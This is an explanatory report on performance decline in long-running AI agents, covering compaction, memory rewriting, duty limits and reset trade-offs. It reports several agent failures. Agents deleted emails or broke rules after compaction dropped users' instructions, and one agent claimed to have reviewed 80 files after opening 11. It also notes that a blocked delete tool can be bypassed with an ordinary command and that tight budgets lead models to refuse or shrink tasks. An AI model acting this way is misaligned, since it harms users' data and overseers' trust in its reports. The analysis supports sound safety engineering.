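In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on three kinds of long job: reproducing a research paper, rebuilding a program from scratch and training a small language model. They kept the harness the same and varied the context length that triggered compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

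Agents that compacted more often did not do better, as they should have if compaction worked like rest. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, compared with at most about twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold, and GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. Frequent compaction harmed the older GPT-5.3-Codex when it was reproducing papers. It scored 0.38 out of 1 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

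Compaction did not improve the two newer models' scores, and it carried little risk of lowering them. But even the highest compaction threshold was only 38% of their million-token windows, so their contexts may never have grown long enough for performance to degrade. The experiment can't show whether compaction would restore an agent's performance at 900,000 tokens.

Salle and colleagues also compared five ways of compacting at the lowest threshold. None beat the default, in which the model writes its own summary. Saving the full conversation to a file, so the agent could look up anything missing from the summary, made no clear difference for the newer models, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 was unaffected. The comparison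 used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per set-up, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The researchers think these tasks are unusually forgiving, because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved in its files. They did not test full resets or sub-agents, so their study lacks the same comparison that Anthropic's accounts do. Researchers could make that comparison by copying a session at several points, continuing each copy with the full context, a summary or a handoff note, and scoring all the copies on the same next piece of work.

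### Instructions lost in compaction

An agent can reopen its files after compaction, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation. In the program-rebuilding task, the opening message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness's instructions were to include constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule left out of one rarely reappears in later ones.

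Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. But the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can tell from a half-built feature what it is supposed to build, but nothing in the files shows that it should ask before deleting something.

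In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in which OpenClaw tried to delete a user's emails. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to make them until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The rule was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 where the summary kept the rule. Repeating the rule in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. Some may have remained because a summary could also redescribe the job as deleting emails, as happened in one session.

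In a larger test by Wang and colleagues, only 17% of instructions survived compaction, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions. Wang's team mostly used smaller models and inserted the instructions into long conversations about other things, which probably made them easier to lose.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of cases. GLM-5.1 broke none with the summaries in this test, but in a separate set of harder cases it broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. The model's tendency to follow rules hadn't changed, so the difference came from the content of the summaries.

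This kind of loss is fairly easy to prevent. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that the harness did not compact. When a user had given the same rule in conversation, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Adding the rules back word for word after each compaction reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's instructions and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

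### Dreaming

The notes an agent keeps between sessions can degrade over weeks, and resets and compaction don't repair them. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" to repair such notes (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). It is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memory. It looks for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on, and shared team preferences. It then reorganises the memory, either automatically or after a person approves the changes.

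In the earlier meal planner example, dreaming might use the message about cheese to delete the outdated entry about dairy. But dreaming is another rewrite, and it could lose details just as the earlier rewrite lost that entry's end date. Someone reviewing the changes could catch such a loss if they knew what the original note contained.

The announcement reports only one measured benefit, from Harvey, a company that uses the service for legal work. In Harvey's own tests, its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have finished at most about 17% of their tasks before. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or describe a control group.

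Harvey's agents remembered things like workarounds for particular file types, so they probably became better than they had ever been, which is closer to the effect of training than of rest. To show that dreaming restores lost performance, researchers would have to let an agent's memory deteriorate over many sessions, run the dreaming process, and check whether the agent could again answer the questions it had got right at the start.

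## Should agents have duty limits?

An operator could also reset an agent on a schedule, without waiting for signs that it has got worse. Airline pilots, for example, have to stop after a set number of hours whether or not they feel tired. A duty limit for an agent might be a maximum number of hours, steps or tokens before it has to stop or hand over to a fresh session. Whether that makes sense depends on why such limits work for people and how much is lost in each handoff.

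### How airlines limit pilots' hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) took effect in January 2014 as Part 117 of the aviation regulations. It covers passenger airlines and sets these limits for a crew with no spare pilots:

| What the rules cover | Limit |
|---|---|
| Flight time in one duty period | At most 8 or 9 hours |
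| Duty period, from reporting for work to parking after the last flight | At most 9 to 14 hours |
| Rest before a duty period | At least 10 hours, including a chance to sleep for 8 |
| Time off in any week | At least 30 hours in a row |
| Duty periods added together | At most 60 hours in a week and 190 in 28 days |
| Flight time added together | At most 100 hours in 28 days and 1,000 in a year |

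Limits on pilots' hours depend on when they start and how many flights they make. The pilots' union ALPA lists a maximum of nine hours' flying for pilots who report between 5 a.m. and 8 p.m., and eight for everyone else. According to eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, a pilot who starts at 8 a.m. can be on duty for 14 hours with one or two flights, but only 11.5 hours with seven or more. A pilot who starts at 2 a.m. can be on duty for nine hours, regardless of the number of flights. The FAA shortened the limits for night work because of the body clock, and for multiple flights because takeoffs and landings are the most demanding and most safety-critical parts of the job.

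The rules also allow longer duty periods when something unexpected happens. If it happens before takeoff, the captain and the airline can extend the duty period by up to two hours. If it happens after takeoff, they can extend it for as long as it takes to land safely.

Time is a usable measure for people because the main causes of fatigue are easy to record, while fatigue itself is hard to measure. The FAA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Aviation Safety* (2010) notes that there is no biological marker for fatigue and no simple test of how a person will respond to lost sleep, and that people can understate their own impairment. But an airline knows when a pilot's last shift ended, and most people need about eight hours of sleep. The FAA at first proposed that airlines also evaluate each pilot for fatigue, then dropped the idea as too costly or impractical. Pilots still have to declare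 themselves fit before each flight, and an airline can't let them continue if they report being too tired.

An airline can exceed the fixed limits if the FAA approves its fatigue risk management system as at least equally safe. Under such a system, the airline collects fatigue reports, compares them with work schedules and flight data, and changes the schedules that cause problems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, regards these systems as a supplement to fixed rules, not a replacement.

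A limit also has to be worth its cost. The FAA exempted cargo airlines from its duty limits, even though it considers the causes of fatigue universal. It estimated that compliance would cost them $306 million, while avoiding one fatal cargo crash would be worth $20 million to $33 million.

### The Bing cap

The best-known duty limit for an AI system applied to the chatbot version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft released it in February 2023, using a model from OpenAI. About a week later, Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the chatbot could get "a bit testy" in long chats and that Microsoft was considering limits. In one exchange, it told a user who turned out to be a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry".

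Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It explained that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". After five turns, users had to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft added that most people found their answer within five turns but gave no figures for how quality changed from turn to turn, so it's hard to tell whether five was the right number.

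Within days, Microsoft raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. On 8 March it rose to 10 and 120, which a Microsoft executive credited to progress on quality, according to Digital Trends. By September, seven months after Microsoft introduced the cap to stop the model getting confused, the limit was 30 turns per session. Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote that nobody reached it and that it was by then "more of a bot throttling mechanism" and a reminder to start a new conversation, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

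### Limits in current products

Developers can now cap agents in several ways, mostly to control cost. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes settings that limit the number of tool-use turns and the dollars spent. Both are unlimited by default, though Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in commercial use. OpenAI's kit for building agents stops a run with an error when it exceeds the set number of turns. The data platform Narrative says its own cap protects against runaway loops and limits cost.

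You can often tell what a cap is for by whether its count resets when the harness clears or shortens the context. A cap meant to prevent decline should reset, because the harness has removed at least some of what was causing the problem, but a spending cap shouldn't, because the money is already spent. Bing had both kinds. Its per-session count reset with every new topic but its daily count did not, so the daily cap can't have been necessary to keep individual chats from getting confused.

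By this test, Anthropic's newer token budgets are spending caps. In *Task budgets*, the developer gives the model a number of tokens for the whole job, and the model sees a countdown as it works. If the harness compacts the conversation, the developer can pass on the remaining budget so that the countdown doesn't restart. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt, much as a pilot may exceed the limit to land.

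A countdown can also make the work worse. Anthropic warns that if the token budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early. This resembles the "context anxiety" of Claude Sonnet 4.5, except that here the developer causes it by setting the budget too low.

Limits on context use usually serve to keep the session from running out of room, though they look more like rest breaks. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes an agent that compacts its session when it reaches 90% of the context window, because the model provider would reject a request that no longer fits. Developers can lower this threshold, and the benefit Docker mentions is smaller and cheaper requests. An agent from Avala AI instead monitors its output and ends a run after three turns with minimal output.

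Companies chose all of these limits themselves, and customers of the developer tools can usually change them or leave them off. An airline can't change or drop its duty limits without the FAA's approval.

### When a reset is worth its cost

A simple model shows when a limit would help. Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake at the *k*th step after a reset is

risk at step *k* = *a* + *b* × *k*

Here *a* is the risk the agent always has, and *b* is how much the risk rises with each step. Each handoff adds a risk *c*, because the note may leave out something important.

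If a task has *N* steps and the operator resets the agent every *n* steps, there are *N*/*n* sessions. Each session adds about *an* + *bn*²/2 to the total risk, and there are roughly as many handoffs as sessions. This gives

total risk ≈ *N* × (*a* + *bn*/2 + *c*/*n*)

P(success) ≈ e^(−total risk)

A longer interval increases the *bn*/2 term, because the agent spends more time in a worn state, and reduces the *c*/*n* term, because there are fewer handoffs. The total is lowest when

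*n* = √(2*c*/*b*)

The constant risk *a* doesn't appear in this formula, since resets do nothing about it.

The table uses invented numbers: 1,000 steps, *a* = 0.0001 and *c* = 0.05, so each handoff has about a 5% chance of ruining the job. It doesn't count a handoff after the last session, because none is needed.

| Reset | Success if *b* = 0.00001 | Success if *b* = 0.000001 | Success if *b* = 0 |
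|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6% | 55% | 90% |
| Every 500 steps | 7% | 67% | 86% |
| Every 200 steps | 27% | 67% | 74% |
| Every 100 steps | 35% | 55% | 58% |
| Every 50 steps | 27% | 34% | 35% |
| Every 10 steps | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

In the first column, the best interval is √(2 × 0.05/0.00001), or 100 steps. Resetting every ten steps is as bad as never resetting, because the agent goes through 99 handoffs. If the risk doesn't rise, as in the last column, every reset lowers the chance of success.

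Short tasks shouldn't have resets, even when the risk rises as the task goes on. One reset halfway through a task of *N* steps removes *bN*²/4 of risk and adds *c*, so it helps only if the task is longer than 2√(*c*/*b*) steps. With the first column's numbers, that is about 141 steps.

Better handoff notes can matter as much as better timing. If *c* fell from 0.05 to 0.005, the best interval would drop to about 32 steps and success would rise from 35% to 66%.

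Nobody has measured *b* and *c* for a current agent on real work, and there is limited evidence that the risk rises within a task at all. The model also assumes that a reset returns the risk to *a*, which won't happen if the first session left a broken file behind.

### Fixed limits and limits based on condition

The case for a fixed limit is that it is simple and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. An auditor can check the log to see whether an agent stopped at, say, step 400. The limit still applies when an agent reports that its work is going well, as agents often do when it isn't. Alarms based on the agent's behaviour are also too unreliable early in a run to replace a fixed limit, at least where a failure would be serious.

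The main argument against duty limits is that the best limit keeps changing. Using the table's figures, suppose an operator finds that resetting every 100 steps works best, then switches to a model whose *b* is ten times smaller. Resetting every 100 steps now gives 55% success, the same as never resetting, while resetting every 200 to 500 steps would give 67%. With a model whose risk doesn't rise, the old limit would cut success from 90% to 58%.

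Duty limits for people can stay the same for years, because a pilot hired this year needs about as much sleep as one hired in 2012. eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* lists no amendment to the weekly, monthly and yearly limits since 2013. By contrast, Microsoft loosened the Bing cap several times in under three weeks, and Anthropic dropped resets for Claude Opus 4.5 that Sonnet 4.5 had needed.

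Fatigue risk management offers a way to combine the two. An operator could start with a fixed limit and lengthen it once tests show that longer sessions are just as safe. The operator would need to repeat the tests whenever the model or the harness changed. Testing should be easier than it is for airlines, because an operator can copy an agent late in a long session and give each copy a different task.

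### What should a limit count?

Hours are a poor unit for agents' duty limits. Suppose one agent takes 30 steps and spends four hours waiting for a test suite to finish, while another takes 600 steps in 40 minutes. A two-hour limit would stop the first agent but not the second, even though waiting doesn't affect a model and 600 steps might.

| What the limit counts | Argument for it | Main weakness |
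|---|---|---|
| Hours | Easy to check, and useful for controlling delays | Includes waiting, and ignores how fast the agent works |
| Tokens in the context | Closest to the cause of context rot | Treats useful notes and repeated mistakes the same |
| Steps | Easy to count, and each step is a chance to go wrong | One step may read a line, and another may load a huge log file |
| Detected errors | Responds to actual trouble | Misses errors that nobody detects, and may stop agents that would have recovered |

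A limit on tokens in the context is probably the best of these for preventing decline, since length alone can hurt performance and the harness already counts tokens. But each model needs its own threshold, because some models' performance drops far more than others' as the context fills.

If a duty limit is based on detected errors, it should count only errors the agent hasn't fixed after several attempts. By that point, failed solutions are also filling up the agent's context.

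A sensible limit would also let the agent finish or undo its current operation, then write the handoff note, before stopping. If a harness cuts off an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases, the next session may start with some records in both databases and some in neither.

### Checks before risky actions

Another kind of rule requires a check before the agent does something hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending money or releasing software, regardless of how long it has worked. The check could be a person's approval, an automatic test, or a review by a fresh agent that reads the original instructions and the proposed action.

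Suppose a job includes five such actions, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one bad action is then about 10%. If a check catches 80% of the bad ones, the chance that one gets through falls to about 2%. This requires five reviews, but the agent loses no context. These numbers are also invented, but the check works equally well whether the agent got worse with time or misunderstood the job in its first minute.

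Developers can already set this up. Anthropic's kit lets them block particular tools or require approval before a tool runs. The harness enforces the rule, so compaction can't remove it. If Summer Yue's email agent had needed her approval through the harness for every deletion, she could have refused each one even after the agent lost her instruction.

The rule has to cover every way of getting the same result. According to Anthropic, when the harness refuses a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it can't continue. An agent that can't use the "delete" tool might therefore still delete the file with an ordinary command.

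Operators also have to keep the number of approval requests low. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless actions a day while watching for the rare dangerous one has much the same job as the observers in Mackworth's experiment, who soon began to miss signals.

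## Where does the comparison with fatigue hold, and where does it fail?

The table applies the five tests for fatigue to four kinds of decline in agents.

| Kind of decline | Same task goes worse? | Amount of work is the cause? | Spreads to unrelated tasks? | Rest alone restores it? | Agent misjudges itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context rot | Yes in 2025 models, but almost gone in GPT-6 Astra when finding a passage | Partly: blank text does harm, but so does a log file opened in the first minute | Yes: arithmetic, general knowledge and programming all suffered | No | Not tested |
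| Self-conditioning | Yes, mostly without thinking | No: errors do the harm | Not tested | No | Perhaps: wrong answers in the context raised confidence |
| Persona and goal drift | Behaviour changes, but skill may not | No: topic and pressure matter more | Style does | No | Mixed: some models named the right goal but didn't follow it |
| Agent aging | Yes, when the agent relies on summaries or search | Partly: a longer history has more similar entries to confuse | Only to tasks that need the damaged memory | No | Often: replies with a missing fact looked complete |

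None of the four passes every test. Context rot comes closest, because even error-free text lowered scores on several kinds of task. But it comes from the amount of text in the context, which can be large before the agent has done any work.

The last test is hard to apply because many agents are overconfident from early in a run. The short sleepers judged themselves less accurately as their lapses increased. But an overconfident agent may misjudge itself as badly in the first hour as in the fifth, so its overconfidence isn't evidence of a decline.

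### Idle agents, copies and rollbacks

A tired programmer recovers with a night's sleep, but a coding agent that stops at 6 p.m. and resumes at 9 a.m. has recovered nothing, because waiting doesn't change its context.

In one case, agents performed worse after a break. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change to its coding agent. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The bug lasted 15 days, and Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce it at first.

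This looked a lot like fatigue, but the harness caused it and the idle hour only triggered it. Two other changes in the same weeks, a lower default for how much Claude thought and an instruction to write less, made it seem worse even in new sessions. An operator who notices a decline should therefore check whether the software has changed and whether a new session has the same problem.

Unlike human fatigue, an agent's decline can pass to a fresh copy of the model that is given the agent's transcript. A surgeon who takes over from an exhausted colleague doesn't become exhausted by reading the notes. Several models inherited goal drift from GPT-4o mini's transcripts, but GPT-5.1 mostly didn't, so the harm depends on both the transcript and the model reading it.

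The operator could also roll the run back by restoring the context and files as they were in the second hour. The agent would then be exactly as capable as it was at that point, but it would lose everything it had learned since.

Whether a rollback helps depends on what the agent learned in the discarded hours. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Accumulated experience usually improved an agent's next solution because it preserved useful discoveries, but sometimes it preserved a wrong conclusion or kept the agent on a mediocre approach. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. A routine rollback would probably have hurt most of these agents, though it could have helped one that was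 stuck on a bad idea.

### Why the content of the work matters

In the running-sum experiment, models without thinking did much better after a correct history than after an equally long one full of errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives a more detailed example, in which small models tend to repeat a tool call after it fails. The researchers kept the failed call the same and changed how the transcript reported it. Shortening the error message or adding a hint about the correct format had no clear effect. Quoting the failed call a second time made the models slightly more likely to repeat it.

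Telling the model not to repeat failed calls didn't help either. The instruction raised the estimated probability of a repeat by 7%, but the range ran from 7% lower to 23% higher, so the true effect could be zero. This fits a model that copies what is in its context. Rest would not help such a model, but leaving the failed call out of the error message might help a little.

### When agents get better with practice

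People usually improve at a task with practice, at least until they tire. The models in the running-sum experiment got worse from turn to turn, but they had little chance to learn from practice. The researchers had given them the method and the numbers, and nobody told them when an answer was wrong.

Agents can improve over many hours when they get useful feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, has 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematical proof. Agents can run tests, submit their work to a hidden judge and use the results to revise it. The researchers ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task for 12 hours. Average scores rose throughout and closely followed this curve:

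S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of it, and β sets how sharply the score rises. Suppose t_mid is two hours and β is 1. The agent reaches 50% of the maximum after two hours, 83% after ten and 86% after twelve. The last two hours add only about 2 percentage points, compared with 50 for the first two. Progress can slow like this because the easy improvements come first, so the slowdown alone doesn't show that the agent is tiring.

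However, the curve doesn't rule out fatigue, because S(t) is the best score so far and can never fall. If an agent's new attempts got worse on average but one occasionally beat the previous best, the curve would still rise.

A comparison with restarts is better evidence of learning. Agents that kept their experience did better than agents that made several independent attempts. Independent attempts also offer many chances to get lucky, so the advantage of keeping experience probably came from learning.

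Agents may still make poorer use of a setback than people do. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared agents with college students on unfamiliar games whose rules they had to discover. After an episode with a lower score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and the agents 22%. The agents' actions also varied less from one episode to the next (average similarity 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the students). The researchers suggest that agents tend to repeat a reliable strategy even when a better one exists. This repetition can look like a tired person's rigid thinking, but it also helped agents on games that required long, exact sequences of actions.

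### Is some of the tiredness imitation?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many complaints about long shifts and dull jobs. A model may write like a tired person because its context resembles a situation in which people write that way. This could happen without any loss of ability.

The "winter break" theory of December 2023 was an early version of this idea. Users had complained that ChatGPT was getting lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a date in either May or December. In results that Willison quoted, the 477 answers for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086. If the date had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in four million tries.

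The December answers were about 5% shorter, but length doesn't show whether the code worked. One task and two dates are also too few to show that holidays were the reason. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the theory unproven and quoted OpenAI as saying the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". Fatigue can't explain the difference, because changing the date doesn't change how much work the model has done.

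In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas describes a 2026 experiment on thankless work. In 3,680 sessions, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. In half of them, a manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

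The models then rated their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. After the grinding version, they were more likely to question whether the system was legitimate, and their agreement rose most for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were small, between 2% and 5% of the scale. Claude's was the largest, at 0.6 standard deviations. Pay and the manager's tone made little difference.

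In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves. Fresh agents that read notes from the grinding sessions shifted in the same direction, even though their own work was light. The notes almost always described the working conditions but rarely mentioned politics.

The survey recorded the models' answers but didn't measure whether their summaries got worse. The grinding version also combined more rounds of work with unfair treatment, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. Imas accepts that the models were in a sense role-playing. To separate the causes, researchers could give another group five or six rounds of revision with useful feedback, then score every group on the same new document.

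Repeated rejection can produce much more dramatic language. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and told them after each answer that it was wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemma expressed strong negative emotion in over 70% of these eight-turn conversations, compared with below 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

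The large differences between model families suggest that a long run of failed work does not have this effect on every language model. Soligo and colleagues trace the differences to later training. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed frustration at similar rates before that training, but afterwards Gemma expressed more and the other two less.

The researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not drop. A model can therefore stop sounding distressed without becoming better or worse at ordinary problems. But those tests started with a clean context, so they don't show whether Gemma's work gets worse after eight rejections.

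When the researchers gave the calmer Gemma most of a highly frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. No model they tested recovered reliably. This is another case of a fresh copy taking on a state from text.

Models that imitate people sometimes respond to tedious work without boredom or complaint. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, a 2026 study, had language models play participants in a classic psychology experiment that involves turning pegs for no purpose. The simulated participants often treated this as meditation or a test of concentration rather than finding it boring, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions to keep the task dull. Human writing contains many reactions to tedious work, and a model may reproduce any of them.

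Some behaviour that looks lazy can be explained without fatigue. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files, and that it claimed to have done them all but had opened only 11. Researchers whom Nolan interviewed blame training that rewards models for using less computing power or for taking the easiest route to a goal. A model trained this way might skip files from the start, while a tiring model would skip more as it went on, so checking where the skipped files fall in the sequence would help to tell the two apart. The files should be given in random order, in case the later ones are harder.

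### Other comparisons

Fatigue competes with several other ways of describing the decline, and they lead to different remedies:

| Comparison | Prediction | Remedy | Result that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More work does more harm, and rest helps | Breaks and duty limits | Waiting has no effect on the model |
| Software aging | Clutter builds up with use, and a restart clears it | Scheduled restarts | A restart can also remove useful knowledge |
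| Contaminated record | Errors do more harm than correct work, and a copy inherits them | Correct the record and check it against the world | Blank filler also lowers scores |
| Distraction | Irrelevant text does harm, especially if it resembles the answer | Remove clutter or use sub-agents | Scores fall even when the model can't attend to the filler |
| Compounding errors | Each step is as reliable as the last, but long tasks fail more often | More reliable steps and more checks | Accuracy per step fell in the running-sum task |

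Software aging is the tendency of a program to slow down or become unstable the longer it runs, often because it fails to release memory it no longer needs. In 1995, Yennun Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy called software rejuvenation, which means periodically stopping the program and restarting it in a clean state. This is similar to resetting an AI agent's context, and it doesn't depend on the program being tired.

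The comparison fails for restarts, because a context reset can remove information that the agent needs. Restarting a program clears memory that the program failed to release. That memory is useless, so the only loss is the time the restart takes.

Ordinary software aging can also affect an agent indirectly. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) ran four applications written by language models under long workloads and found signs of aging in all of them, including steadily rising memory use. A follow-up, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), found that some human-written programs aged as much as the generated ones or more, though the programs compared weren't exact equivalents. If an agent starts a test server on Monday and the server has slowed down by Wednesday, tests may time out even though the agent is working as well as before. The fix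 would be to restart the server rather than reset the agent.

Software testing is a more useful model than sleep for dealing with damaged memory. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers have standard tests to catch faults introduced by a software update, while long-lived agents have no established equivalent. An operator could build one by asking the agent the same questions about its stored facts before and after every change of model or memory system.

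The wrong comparison can lead to a useless remedy. Suppose an accounting agent saves the wrong exchange rate in a file at step 40, and by step 300 most of its invoices are wrong. A break would not help, and a restart would load the same file. Removing clutter from the context would leave the wrong rate in the file, and more reliable arithmetic would only apply it more consistently. The operator has to find the wrong rate, correct it and redo the invoices, as with any contaminated record.

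But this comparison doesn't cover every case either. If the agent had the right rate and overlooked it among hundreds of similar figures, distraction would be a better description. If it made one slip in 300 otherwise reliable steps, compounding errors would be enough to explain the failure.

### Is "fatigue" a useful word?

Marwah and colleagues chose the term "cognitive fatigue" because it is easy to interpret, but they call it "an intentional analogy" and make no claim about cognition or experience in models. They warn that taking the term literally could mislead users or make models seem more capable than they are. They present reliability over long outputs as something to monitor while the model is running.

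Benchmarks usually test agents that start each task fresh, and an operator may assume that the same score applies after five hours. The best argument for the word "fatigue" is that it reminds people that performance can depend on the agent's current state, should be measured late in a run, and may be recoverable. A manager who knows nothing about attention or compaction can understand this immediately.

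The argument against the comparison is that people also apply what they know about tiredness to models. They may expect a pause to help, or assume that one condition explains every late failure. When Gemma writes that it is breaking down, someone who already thinks of models as getting tired is more likely to read this as a report of how it feels. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether such outputs reflect internal states, role-play or patterns from training, and a drop in test scores can't show which it is.

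The term "aging" has a similar problem. It suggests permanent wear, but an operator who has kept the original conversations can restore notes the agent has lost.

"Fatigue" is more useful for raising the possibility of a decline than for explaining one. An email agent might delete messages without permission because the second compaction removed the user's rule against deleting anything. Reporting that cause gives an engineer something to repair, whereas reporting that the agent "got tired" does not.
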